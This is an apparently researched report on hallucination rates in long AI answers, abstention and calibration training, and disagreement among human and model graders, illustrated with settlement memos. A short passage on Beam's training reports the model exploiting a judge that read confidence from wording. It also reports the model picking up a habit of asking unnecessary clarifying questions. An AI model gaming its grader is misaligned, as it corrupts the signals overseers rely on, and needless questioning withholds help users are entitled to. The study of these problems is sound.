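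Some evidence suggests that the format itself matters. In four of the models, Islam and colleagues identified the internal components that contributed most to each answer. When a model got a fact right in both formats, its two answers relied on more similar components than when it got the fact right in only one. A simple statistical model could use this similarity to tell the two groups of facts apart about three times in four, compared with half the time for guessing.

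These results are hard to apply to the leading models. Islam and colleagues suggest that the 73–78% range is intrinsic to modern language models, because it hardly changed with size, but very accurate models must fall outside it. A model that gets 99% of facts right in both formats must be consistent on at least 98% of them. The study is good evidence that small models lose facts when they answer at greater length, but a large model with web search could lose far fewer.

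### Why longer answers contain more errors

A larger model's accuracy also fell as its answers got longer, but by much less. Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, for biographies of 183 people in about 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500 words. Precision was 94.5% at 100 words, 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. For descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, precision fell from 98.1% at 100 words to 96.9% at 500.

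A four-point drop in accuracy understates the increase in false claims a reader sees, because the longer biography also contains more claims. If the number of claims is proportional to length, a 500-word biography would have almost nine times as many false claims as a 100-word one. The extra 400 words would have an error rate of about 10.5%, nearly double that of the first 100.

Zhao and colleagues tested three explanations. The first was that early mistakes cause later ones. They made the opening sentence of each biography false (for example, by changing a birth date) and had GPT-4o continue. The remaining sentences were 91.2% accurate, compared with 90.8% after the original opening, so the false opening did not reduce later accuracy.

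They then tested whether a lot of preceding text makes a model less accurate. GPT-4o wrote a 200-word section on each person's career after a section on early life that ranged from about 100 to 400 words. Precision in the career section barely changed, from 92.5% to 92.3%.

The explanation that fit the results was that GPT-4o ran out of facts it could recall reliably, which Zhao and colleagues call "facts exhaustion". It was 2.3 to 2.9 points less accurate when it wrote 400 words about one topic, such as a person's early life, than when it split the 400 words between two topics. If the same holds for newer models, a lawyer who asks for ten pages on an obscure county judge will probably get some invented facts, while ten pages on a well-documented area of law might be fine.

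This could also help reconcile the two studies. SLAQ's long requests specify which facts to give, so the model answering them can't choose the ones it knows best. But the model that wrote the questions had to find five facts per article and may have run short of prominent ones in the same way.

### How small error rates add up

Even if the error rate per claim stayed the same, a long answer would be more likely than a short one to contain a mistake. If each claim has a probability *p* of being false, and the errors are independent, the chance that an answer with *n* claims contains at least one error is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For a memo with 40 claims and a 1% error rate, that is 1 − 0.99<sup>40</sup>, or about 33%.

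| Error rate per claim | 10 claims | 40 claims | 100 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 4% | 10% |
| 1% | 10% | 33% | 63% |
| 5% | 40% | 87% | 99% |

To keep the chance of any error in a 40-claim memo below 5%, a model could make only about one false claim in 780.

Errors probably cluster rather than occur independently, which usually makes most answers more reliable and a few less reliable. Suppose a model writes memos of 40 claims each, making no errors on familiar law but getting 10% of claims wrong on obscure law, and a firm needs equal numbers of both. The average error rate is 5%, but only 49% of the memos contain an error, compared with 87% if the same number of errors were spread independently across all the memos. The memos on obscure law average four errors each, and almost all of them have at least one. A lawyer who can tell which kind of memo she is reading benefits from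 the clustering, because she knows which memos need the most checking.

Zhao and colleagues found that false claims cluster only weakly within a biography. A false claim made the next claim slightly more likely to be false, with a correlation of about 0.1, and had no clear effect on claims after that. But their calculation compares each claim with the average for the same biography, so it can't show whether some biographies have far more errors than others. The runs in SLAQ suggest that this second kind of clustering may be large.

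OpenAI published figures in 2025 that allow a rough check on ordinary ChatGPT conversations with web browsing. For its o3 model, 12.7% of claims were wrong, and the average response contained 7.7 correct claims. If errors were independent and every response had the average number of claims, about 70% of responses would contain an error. OpenAI found a major error in 22.0%. For gpt-5-thinking, 4.5% of claims were wrong, which implies errors in about 29% of responses under the same assumptions, and OpenAI found major errors in 4.8%. Clustering of errors can't fully explain these gaps, because the claim figures include minor errors and the response figures don't. Still, the comparison shows that converting one kind of rate into the other with the formula alone can be misleading.

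### HalluHard

The long-answer tests so far mostly ask for encyclopedia facts. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) is meant to be closer to professional work. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, academic research and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. In one legal question, a mechanic is on trial for assaulting a nurse. A witness would testify that the mechanic said the night before the assault that he planned to visit his mother in a city 1,000 miles away. The model must say whether the testimony is admissible.

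Each conversation has three turns. After the model answers the opening question, another language model reads the conversation and writes a natural follow-up, then does the same after the second answer. Except in programming conversations, the model is told to support its factual statements with citations in the text.

A judging program extracts claims that come with a citation, finds the cited source and reads it in full where it can, including PDFs. This fixes a weakness of SAFE, which uses only the short snippets that Google returns. A claim counts as a hallucination if the source doesn't exist as cited or doesn't support what the model wrote. The hallucination rate is the share of extracted, verifiable claims that are hallucinations. In programming, it is the share of whole responses that contain an invented package, function or similar error.

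To limit costs, Fan and colleagues used 100 opening questions in each of the three citation domains and sampled up to five claims per response. The table gives hallucination rates for two of the strongest models they tested.

| | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
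| Medical guidelines | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Web search helped a great deal on average, but it didn't help GPT-5.2 Thinking with legal cases or Opus 4.5 with programming. Opus 4.5 had a lower average error rate than GPT-5.2 Thinking with search, but a higher one without it. A firm that chose between them using tests without search would have picked the worse model for a product that uses search.

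More reasoning didn't reliably help either. On legal cases, GPT-5.2's rate was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% at the low setting, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Fan and colleagues point out that models tend to write longer, more detailed answers when they reason more, which gives them more chances to go wrong.

In the three domains with citations, error rates rose in later turns. In the research conversations, models repeated 4% to 20% of their incorrect references from the first turn, depending on the model. In programming, error rates fell over the conversation, probably because the requests narrowed from building a whole program to fixing one function.

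Search reduced false references more than misreported content. In the research domain, GPT-5.2 Thinking cited a nonexistent or wrongly described source in 28.1% of claims without search and 6.4% with it. Subtracting these figures from the total failure rates gives the share of claims that cite a real source that doesn't support them. That share barely changed, from 47% without search to 46% with it. For Opus 4.5, search reduced both, with false references falling from 38.6% to 7.0% and misreported content from 45% to 23%. Part of the problem was that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links they found.

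For a lawyer, misreported content is more dangerous than an invented case, because she can't discover it without reading the source.

Fan and colleagues checked their judging program on about 120 claims that two graduate students had marked. The program matched the students' consensus on 97.0% of decisions about whether the source existed and 87.9% of those about content. The students agreed with each other on 93.5% and 92.5%, respectively. This is a decent result, but all the claims came from ten research answers, so it is weak evidence of how well the program judges legal or medical claims.

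### How 1% and 65% can describe the same model

OpenAI reported that gpt-5-thinking, without web access, got 1.1% of its claims wrong on LongFact's concept questions and 1.4% on its object questions. Fan and colleagues found that the same model, also without web access, had an average hallucination rate of 64.8% on their benchmark, HalluHard. Results also differed widely when models could search the web. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a hallucination rate below 1% for GPT-5.2 Thinking on ChatGPT requests about legal and regulatory matters, but the model's rate on HalluHard's legal cases was 35.6%.

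Part of the gap exists because HalluHard's questions are harder than LongFact's. A LongFact question asks for a detailed answer on a broad, well-documented subject, and the model can choose which facts to include. HalluHard's questions require specific sources, and half of its research questions come from papers with only 5 to 30 citations. Its follow-up questions then ask for more detail.

A model's freedom to choose which facts to state can affect its accuracy more than the length of its answer. OpenAI found that gpt-5-thinking without web access gave wrong answers to 40% of all questions on SimpleQA, where each short question asks for a specific fact. The model was far more accurate in its long LongFact answers. Citations are also hard for models to recall from memory. The website Human Progress quotes a *Nature* report that GPT-5 got 39% of citations wrong when it couldn't go online.

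The rest of the gap comes from what counts as an error. OpenAI's checker for LongFact marks each claim as true, false or unsure based on any evidence it finds on the web. HalluHard's judge checks whether the specific source the model cited supports the whole claim, and fails the claim if it supports only part. A claim with a legal citation also fails if the citation has the wrong year or page number, even if the rule it describes is correct. The judge ignores claims without a citation, so easy background facts stated without one aren't counted in the total. A rate of 65% therefore doesn't mean that 65% of the model's statements are false.

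Properly separating the effect of difficulty from that of definition would require grading the same answers under both sets of rules. Fan and colleagues' search results are a partial substitute, because they kept the same rules when they turned search on. With search, Opus 4.5's rate on research questions fell from 84.0% to 29.6%. So at least 54 of those 84 points depended on what the model could look up, and a strict definition can't explain them on its own. It is unclear how much of the remaining 30 comes from strictness.

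Error rates clearly don't carry over between these tests, and the ranking of models can change too, even though both tests consist of checkable facts. On SimpleQA without web access, o3 answered 46% of questions wrong and GPT-4o 52%, so o3 looked slightly more reliable. On FActScore's biographies, also without web access, OpenAI found that 24.2% of o3's claims were wrong, compared with 5.6% of GPT-4o's. A buyer who chose o3 to write biographies because of its short-answer results would have got more than four times as many false claims per hundred as with GPT-4o.

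Which of these figures applies to a lawyer depends on what she asks for. The LongFact figure is probably closer if she wants a general explanation of how settlement offers work, but HalluHard is the better guide if she wants a memo that cites particular precedents with page numbers.

### Newer models

The newest models Fan and colleagues tested came out in late 2025. There seem to be no published HalluHard results for the leading models of late 2026, which have improved greatly on short factual questions. Their hallucination rates on HalluHard are probably lower too, but the reversal between o3 and GPT-4o is a reason not to assume so.

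OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on ChatGPT conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. It found that Astra made substantially fewer errors than Sol and was less likely to repeat the mistake that the user had flagged. The improvement was largest at very low reasoning settings. OpenAI warns that error rates on these conversations are much higher than in ordinary use, because it selected conversations in which earlier models had made errors. The selection could also exaggerate the difference between the two models if some of the flagged errors were Sol's, because the test would then include questions that Sol, but not Astra, was already known to have answered wrongly.

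## Whether a model that abstains on short questions holds back in long answers

Many of the false claims in long answers would do little harm if models left them out or marked them as doubtful. Some models already do something like this on short questions. Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate of 11% on AA-Omniscience means that it declined most of the questions it couldn't answer correctly. There is little direct evidence that the same model would stop before inventing a verdict while writing a settlement memo for a lawyer. Studies that compare short and long answers have mostly found that models hold back less in long ones.

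### Four ways to hold back

A model that can't answer a short question can simply decline it. In a long answer, it can refuse the whole request, leave out a claim, hedge a claim, or report that experts disagree. Suppose a lawyer asks for a memo on an $80,000 offer. She wants it to cover the cap on damages, the filing deadline, the judge's record in similar cases, and how local juries react when a plaintiff delayed medical treatment. The model writes:

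> State law caps damages for pain and suffering at $250,000. The client probably has two years from the accident to sue, but I am not certain whether last year's amendment changed this. Trial lawyers disagree about how much a delay in treatment hurts a plaintiff here. She should refuse the offer.

A tester who counts refusals would record none, even though the model hedged on the deadline, reported a disagreement about juries and left out the judge's record. Checking the answer claim by claim doesn't solve this problem. In HalluHard, for example, the program that extracts claims from legal answers has instructions to skip hedges and expressions of uncertainty, so it would probably skip the sentence about the deadline. It also can't detect that the model left out the judge's record.

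The omission is hard to interpret because the model may not have known the judge's record, or may have overlooked that part of the request. The lawyer can find out more by asking about the judge separately. If the model answers correctly, the memo left out something useful, but if it invents a record, the omission at least kept a false claim out of the memo.

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) use a similar follow-up in *I-CALM* to judge abstention on short questions. Whenever a model abstains, they ask again and require its best guess. In their main test, the prompt asked for a confidence level, listed principles such as not making assumptions without evidence, and offered 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know". Under this scoring, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when confidence is above 70%. GPT-5 mini abstained on 64% of the questions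 it would have got wrong and 19% of those it would have got right. Its abstentions were therefore reasonably well targeted, but each question asked for a single fact, and the prompt stated the reward for abstaining.

### Niche facts and invented ones

Fan and colleagues also gave models 350 short questions about art, research, science, history and geography. Some were about things that don't exist, such as the elevation of "Mount Everbriar". Others were about real but obscure things, such as the dimensions of a painting by a lesser-known artist or the identifier of a paper with six citations. For art and research, the researchers used the same question templates for real and invented items, so wording couldn't explain a difference in how models answered the two kinds.

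The models abstained more often on the invented items and struggled more with the obscure real ones. Fan and colleagues hypothesize that an invented item has left no consistent trace in the training data, while an obscure real one has left a few. With an obscure real item, the model then has some chance of guessing right, and its training has rewarded guessing. The experiment didn't test this explanation, and some of the invented names may simply have sounded invented. Either way, a lawyer who sees the model decline to answer about a made-up case has learned little about what it will do with a real but obscure one.

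Fan and colleagues report substantially more abstention on these short questions than in HalluHard's long answers. This is consistent with caution not carrying over to long answers, but the questions differed in more than answer length. Many of the short questions had no true answer, or one that hardly any model could supply, while the long ones were about existing law, published research and medical guidelines. The long requests also included instructions to support claims with citations, which may have encouraged models to produce some.

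### Asking for the same facts both ways

*UNCLE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) offers a better comparison because it tests the same facts in both formats. It uses about 4,000 long requests and more than 20,000 short questions on people, companies, films, diseases and astronomical objects. A long request might be for an introduction to *The Godfather* that includes its director, producer, cast, release date and running time. Because the request lists the facts to cover, the tester can look for each one in the answer.

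Yang and colleagues asked a model each short question five times and classed the fact as unknown to the model if it never gave the right answer. They then asked for the facts in both short and long answers, and told the model to express uncertainty about anything it was unsure of.

The ten models rarely expressed uncertainty about facts they didn't know, doing so for 0.8% to 6.0% of those facts in long answers and 0.5% to 5.4% in short ones. Eight models expressed uncertainty about a larger share in short answers, though the difference was sometimes slight, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did so more often in long ones.

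When models hedged in long answers, they often did so on facts they knew. For nine of the ten models, fewer than half of the hedges concerned unknown facts. This somewhat overstates the problem, because a fact that a model got right only once in five attempts still counted as known, and hedging on such a fact is sensible.

The models in this study date from 2024 or earlier, and none was cautious in either format. So the results can't show whether a model that declines most of the short questions it can't answer would also hold back in a memo. Running the same test on Gemini 4 Carbon would be much more informative.

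Yang and colleagues also trained models to express uncertainty and found that training on long answers helped with short ones, "but not vice versa". Developers who train caution on short questions, because those are the easiest to grade, may therefore find that it doesn't carry over to long answers.

### Questions that have no answer

Sometimes a model should hold back because the question has no definite answer, however much the model knows. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 such questions from 20 datasets. In one, a dog owner asks how much prednisone to give at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't state the dog's weight. Others rest on a false premise, concern events after the model's training, depend on personal viewpoint, or have no agreed answer.

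Kirichenko and colleagues count a response as an abstention if it expresses uncertainty, adds a caveat, points out a problem with the question or answers only part of it. A small language model classified the responses, and it was right on 88% of a sample that people had checked. This method can detect hedging that a count of refusals would miss, but a 12% error rate could hide a small difference between two models.

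Abstention varied widely by dataset but hardly improved with model size. Models abstained on nearly all the unanswerable questions in a set called Known Unknowns and on almost none in MediQ, a medical set. A high abstention rate on one kind of unanswerable question is therefore a poor guide to the rate on another kind, even when answers are short.

Kirichenko and colleagues compared two models trained to reason step by step with their original versions and found that the training reduced abstention by 24% on average. The reasoning models often expressed uncertainty in their reasoning but then filled in the missing information and gave a definite final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also found that reasoning models can internally recognize that a problem is unsolvable without saying so. If that is the main problem, models may need training to act on uncertainty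 they already detect, which could be easier than training them to detect it.

Newer work suggests that reasoning doesn't have to reduce caution. In Fan and colleagues' short-question experiment, GPT-5.2 abstained significantly more with reasoning than without, while DeepSeek's models showed the opposite trend. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that the right reward can improve abstention.

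Earlier turns in a conversation can also affect how often a model abstains. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) put a confident statement from the assistant before evidence that was neutral about it. This cut abstention by 31.9 percentage points in Gemma and 6.7 in gpt-oss. When the confident statement came from an insistent user instead, abstention in gpt-oss rose by 41.3 points. That rise may partly reflect the counting rule, since replies saying the model couldn't confirm the user's claim counted as abstentions. In a long memo, many of the model's own confident statements also come before each new claim, but it is unknown whether they have the same effect as an earlier turn in a conversation.

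The purpose of a request could also affect whether a model abstains. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that earlier studies hadn't adequately examined whether a model with the same knowledge abstains less in some deployment contexts than in others. A model might abstain less, for example, when a firm instructs it to "give the client a clear recommendation."

### From mathematics to trivia

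Some evidence suggests that training a model on one subject can improve its ability to estimate its own reliability on others. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on mathematics problems and tested it on SimpleQA's factual questions.

They first tried stating a confidence threshold in each prompt, along with a matching penalty for wrong answers, as in the open rubric that Kalai and colleagues proposed. The trained model's refusal rate hardly changed with the threshold, and the model refused too often even when wrong answers carried no penalty.

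Wu and colleagues then had the model state a confidence *p* between 0 and 1 with each answer. The reward was 2*p* − *p*² for a right answer and −*p*² for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is *q*, the average reward is 2*pq* − *p*², which is highest when *p* equals *q*. A model that is right 60% of the time receives 0.36 on average if it states 60% confidence, but only 0.27 if it states 90% and 0.20 if it states 100%. The highest possible average is *q*², so the model also increases its reward by getting more answers right.

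The table shows the results on SimpleQA. Calibration error is roughly the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. The last row gives the chance that a model is more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, where 50% is no better than a coin toss.

| | Before training | After training | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 6.2% | 5.8% | 54.5% | 43.8% |
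| Calibration error | 0.821 | 0.459 | 0.451 | 0.098 |
| More confident when right | 56.1% | 70.4% | 55.6% | 83.8% |

The model learned almost nothing about trivia but became better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. It was still badly overconfident, since an error of 0.459 with 5.8% accuracy suggests an average stated confidence of about 50%. If it had declined every question where its confidence was below 50%, it would still have answered at least 40% of all questions wrong, compared with at least 80% before training.

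This is transfer from one subject to a very different one. But both tasks have answer keys and require a single final answer, so the study doesn't test transfer to advice.

Wu and colleagues also trained versions that state a confidence for each step of a solution, which is closer to what a memo needs. On 100 very hard mathematics problems, the chance that the model was more confident in a correct step than in an incorrect one rose from 62% to 79%. They didn't need to mark individual steps during training, because they used the lowest confidence in any step as the confidence for the whole solution and based the reward only on whether the final answer was right. Settlement advice has no answer key, so this method can't be used for it.

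### Beam's half point for declining

Large developers now include abstention in their training. Reflection AI trained its first open-weight model to answer factual questions only when it knew the answer (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). A judge gave 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. On average, guessing therefore scores higher than abstaining only when the guess is more than 50% likely to be right, the same threshold as in AA-Omniscience's net score. This threshold is too low for questions such as filing deadlines, where the harm from a wrong answer far outweighs the benefit of a right one.

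Reflection AI first tried a reward with five levels, in which a hedged right answer earned more than an abstention. The judge inferred confidence from wording, and the model learned to exploit this. The company then switched to three levels and counted hedged answers as abstentions, so an answer like "probably two years, but check the amendment" earns 0.5 whether or not two years is right. That rule may be reasonable for trivia, but it does not reward the model for making its hedged answers accurate, and a lawyer would care a great deal whether the tentative answer was right.

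Before the training, Beam gave wrong answers at a high reasoning setting to 41% of the short test questions on which it abstained at a low setting. Afterward, it did so on 12%. According to Reflection AI, the training reduced wrong answers but did not increase right ones.

The company reports these effects on held-out short questions and on AA-Omniscience, so these results don't show whether Beam holds back in long answers. There is reason to doubt that it would do so equally well. The calibration questions made up only about 3% of this stage of training and came with instructions that encouraged short responses. For open-ended conversation, Reflection AI used a different reward, which included a criterion for expressing uncertainty appropriately but also penalized unwarranted refusals and clarifying questions asked in place of an answer.

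The company added that penalty because Beam had begun asking unnecessary questions in ordinary conversation after training on tasks that required it to ask users for missing information. So a habit learned in one format can carry over to another, though the company had to train this one out.

### Leaving out the doubtful parts

Teaching a model to refuse whole requests works badly for long answers. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, compared this approach with what they call calibration-aware generation, which is meant to keep the reliable parts of an answer and drop or soften the rest.

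They scored answers with VeriScore, which combines precision, the share of claims that are supported, with recall, the number of supported claims as a share of a target, capped at 100%. Suppose the target is 20 and an answer contains 20 supported claims and 10 unsupported ones. Precision is 67%, recall is 100%, and the combined score is 80. If the model removes eight of the unsupported claims but also two of the supported ones, precision and recall are both 90% and the score rises to 90. If it refuses the request, the score is zero, even though 20 of its 30 claims would have been supported.

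Luo and colleagues prepared their training examples as follows:

1. A model reasons about a question and writes an answer.
2. VeriScore searches for evidence on the claims in each reasoning step, and the step gets a label, such as "reliable" or "unreliable", based on the share with support.
3. GPT-5 rewrites the answer, keeping what the reliable steps support and removing or softening the rest.
4. The model trains on the labeled reasoning and the rewritten answer, so that it learns to produce both itself.

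When used, the model labels its own reasoning without searching. The two smaller Qwen models in the table also learned from a larger one in a further round of training. Scores are averages over five sets of long-answer questions.

| | Original model | Trained to refuse | Calibration-aware generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 37.9 | 66.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 30.2 | 70.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 44.2 | 73.1 |
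| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 24.2 | 71.8 |

The Qwen models' final answers were also 56% to 63% shorter. Shorter answers tend to be more accurate, so some of the gain may come from writing less. But the reliability labels seem to matter too. Qwen3-14B averaged only 69.7 when it trained on the rewritten answers without the labels. When Luo and colleagues changed "unreliable" labels to "reliable", the answers got longer, which suggests that the model used the labels to decide what to include.

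This is the best evidence here that a model can learn to hold back within a long answer. The method trains models directly on long answers, and those models also did better on two sets of short questions, consistent with Yang and colleagues' finding that training on long answers helps with short ones.

A lawyer might still prefer the longer answer. If a model omits an uncertain precedent without telling her, she won't know to look it up. A line such as "there may be a relevant 2019 appeal, but I can't recall the holding" could be the most useful sentence in the memo, but VeriScore gives no credit for such a warning and doesn't penalize omissions once the answer reaches the target number of claims. The labels also depend on evidence from the web, so they can't cover judgments such as how a jury will react to a particular witness.

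### When no fact is missing

Suppose a client is offered $80,000 to settle, and everyone agrees that she has a 50% chance of winning $200,000 at trial and otherwise gets nothing. A trial is then worth $100,000 on average before costs, which is more than the offer. A client who will lose her house without the money might sensibly accept, while a wealthy one might refuse. More research into the case wouldn't help the model determine which choice is right, because that depends on how the client feels about risk.

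"I don't know" would be a misleading response here. The model could ask about her finances, or advise her to accept if losing would ruin her and otherwise to consider refusing. Neither is abstention in the strict sense, since the model isn't declining for lack of knowledge about the case. Kirichenko and colleagues' broad definition might still count both, along with a bare "it depends". Their benchmark includes moral dilemmas and other questions whose answers depend on personal viewpoint. A model can do well on these without answering directly, but that isn't enough for a client who has to reply to an offer by Friday.

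Recognizing that a legal text is ambiguous is only part of a good answer. Suppose a statute's filing period runs from "the date of injury", and no court has decided whether this means the accident or the diagnosis. A good memo would give both readings, explain which is stronger and why, and advise the client to file by the earlier deadline. The grading instructions in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* count recognizing that an ambiguous question has several interpretations as appropriate abstention. A memo could meet that standard and still be wrong about which reading a court would prefer, or omit the earlier deadline.

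There can also be reasons to hold back other than low confidence. Zong and colleagues imagine an injured person asking friends how long she has to file a claim. A friend who recently filed a similar case in the same court might reasonably answer. A corporate lawyer who doesn't practice in that jurisdiction may break professional rules by answering, even if the answer is right.

Rewards like Beam's don't extend naturally to any of these cases. If no answer can count as correct, the model can never earn the full point, so declining is always its best response. A developer who applied such a reward literally to requests for contested advice would train the model to decline them all.

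A model could also easily learn the opposite habit, adding "lawyers disagree" to every paragraph, if graders rewarded it. Kirichenko and colleagues checked for excessive abstention and found that it was generally not a problem in the models they tested. They could check this because each question in their benchmark was labeled to show whether abstention was appropriate. To run the same check on a settlement memo, someone would first have to establish whether experienced litigators disagree about the point.

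## Checking the graders when experts disagree

Testers can find out whether litigators disagree about a memo by asking several of them to grade it. If they disagree, the model's error rate depends on whose grades the tester counts. The same problem arises when other models do the grading, which is now common because experts are slow and expensive. A model judge can grade inconsistently, or it can consistently err in the same direction.

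### One set of answers, several error rates

In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) took 50 conversations from HealthBench, OpenAI's set of medical conversations for testing models, and deleted the second half of the user's last message in each. Four models replied to each conversation. A reply "over-committed" if it answered as if nothing were missing, instead of asking for the missing information or qualifying its advice. The same four models then each judged all 200 replies. The table shows the share that each judge marked as over-committed.

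| | GPT-5.5 as judge | Claude Opus 4.8 as judge | Grok 4.3 as judge | Gemini 3.5 Flash as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8's replies | 6% | 6% | 10% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5's replies | 14% | 22% | 33% | 36% |
| Grok 4.3's replies | 16% | 22% | 26% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash's replies | 28% | 28% | 44% | 28% |

GPT-5.5 came second when it judged itself and last when Gemini 3.5 Flash judged the same replies. A figure such as "GPT-5.5 over-commits 14% of the time" therefore depends on the judge as well as on GPT-5.5. Some conclusions held with every judge, though, such as Opus 4.8 having the lowest over-commitment rate.

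### Kappa and the intraclass correlation

Raw agreement between graders can be misleading, because two people who pass nearly everything will agree most of the time even if they mark at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two litigators mark 100 memos as acceptable or defective. They both accept 70, both reject 10, and each rejects 10 that the other accepts, so they agree on 80%. But each accepts 80% of the memos, so if they marked at random at that rate, they would still be expected to agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 means no more than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Here it is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38.

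If the litigators had both accepted 40 memos and both rejected 40, they would again have agreed on 80%, but chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.60. Kappa depends on the mix of good and bad answers as well as on the graders, so comparing kappas from different studies is risky. Krippendorff's alpha, which works for more than two graders, is interpreted in much the same way.

These corrected figures can look far worse than raw ones. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), three experts answered multiple-choice questions about each of 24 cancer-research papers. At least two of the three gave the same answer 92% of the time, yet alpha was only 0.34. The 92% reflects an easy standard, since at least two of three experts must agree whenever a question has only two options.

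For scores on a scale, researchers often measure agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers rather than from the graders. Suppose graders score a set of memos. Differences in memo quality contribute 90 units of variance (the average squared distance from the mean), and differences between graders contribute 10. The intraclass correlation is 90/100, or 0.90. If the same graders score memos of very similar quality, whose differences contribute only 10 units, it falls to 10/20, or 0.50, even though the graders disagree no more than before.

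### Slips, unclear criteria and real differences

Suppose one litigator passes a memo and another fails it. The first may have overlooked a wrong deadline on page 6. Or both may have been told to fail "incomplete" memos, but not whether a complete memo must cover the tax on a settlement. Or both may have read carefully and understood the instructions, but disagree about whether juries punish a delay in medical treatment.

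Adding graders reduces errors caused by slips. If each grader independently mismarks 10% of memos, a majority of three mismarks only 2.8%. When an instruction is unclear, extra graders mostly show how many people read it each way, and the remedy is a better rubric. Neither more graders nor a better rubric removes a real disagreement between experts. More graders will measure the split more precisely, while a strict rubric can hide it. For example, if the rubric requires memos to reject any offer below the expected value of a trial, all the graders may agree, but only because the rubric's author has decided the question for them.

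It is hard to tell how much each source of disagreement contributes. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed about 61,000 marks by 186 physicians. Each mark recorded whether a model's answer met one criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Differences in how strict they were explained only 2.4% of the variation in marks, and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% came from the particular case or from chance. Dropping the marks of seven unusually strict or lenient physicians reduced disagreement by 0.06 percentage points, so replacing a few such graders would barely have reduced it.

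Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, compared with 13.4% where the medicine was uncertain and 13.2% where there was no such uncertainty. This is encouraging for testers, who can add missing facts, such as a client's finances in a settlement question, much more easily than they can make litigators agree about juries. But these categories explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. The low figure for uncertain medicine also doesn't show that physicians would choose the same treatment, since they may only have agreed on whether the answer mentioned the uncertainty.

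No physician in this dataset marked the same case twice, so nobody can calculate how much of the 81.8% consists of slips. Slips could account for a lot of it. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined breast biopsies with borderline abnormalities repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

### From answer keys to research reports

Agreement is highest when a grader only has to compare an answer with a key. *QuantEval* (Kang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compared automatic grades with expert marks on 300 answers to finance questions. The two agreed on more than 95% of 200 closed questions and 88.5% of 100 open-ended ones. Even the open-ended questions had a correct answer, and the grader was told to accept any response with roughly the same meaning. Most disagreements were about whether two wordings were equivalent. This is good evidence that a model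 can recognize a paraphrase of a correct answer, but not that it can grade settlement advice, which has no reference answer.

Experts can disagree about whether an answer is correct even when they have a reference answer. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians marked five models' answers to 200 exam-style questions. Each question had one gap to fill, usually with a single medical term. Pairs of physicians agreed on 84% of the answers, with an average kappa of 0.61. The best of nine model judges, Gemini 3 Flash, had a kappa of 0.69 with the physicians' majority verdict.

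The physicians could also say that they lacked the expertise to judge. The typical physician said this for 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. The two model judges that agreed most closely with the physicians never did, which is a drawback for anyone who wants to send doubtful cases to a person.

Dorm and Vesterbacka (2026), in *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science*, studied longer answers. They work for Redpine and were testing its product, a tool that lets models search scientific papers. Each of their 179 medical questions came with two to four claims that a good answer should make. For example, one question asks how frailty relates to stroke risk in certain heart patients, and one of its claims is that the risk rises steadily with frailty. Claude Sonnet 5 judged whether each answer stated, contradicted or didn't address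 each claim.

Three experts then made the same decisions about a sample of answers. The average kappa between two experts was only 0.48, even though the task sounds like simple reading comprehension. Between the judge and an expert, it was 0.59. On the share of claims that each answer covered, the judge's intraclass correlation with the experts' consensus was 0.86, above the experts' own ceiling of 0.74. Before collecting the labels, Dorm and Vesterbacka had set minimum levels of expert agreement for calling a judge adequate. The experts' agreement fell below those levels, so the company gave no verdict on the judge, even though the comparison looked favorable.

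A second judge marked 7.8% of claims as contradicted in the answers that used Redpine's tool, about twice the first judge's 3.8%. But the judges found nearly the same benefit from adding the tool. The share of required claims in the answers rose by 10.0 percentage points according to the first judge and 9.5 according to the second.

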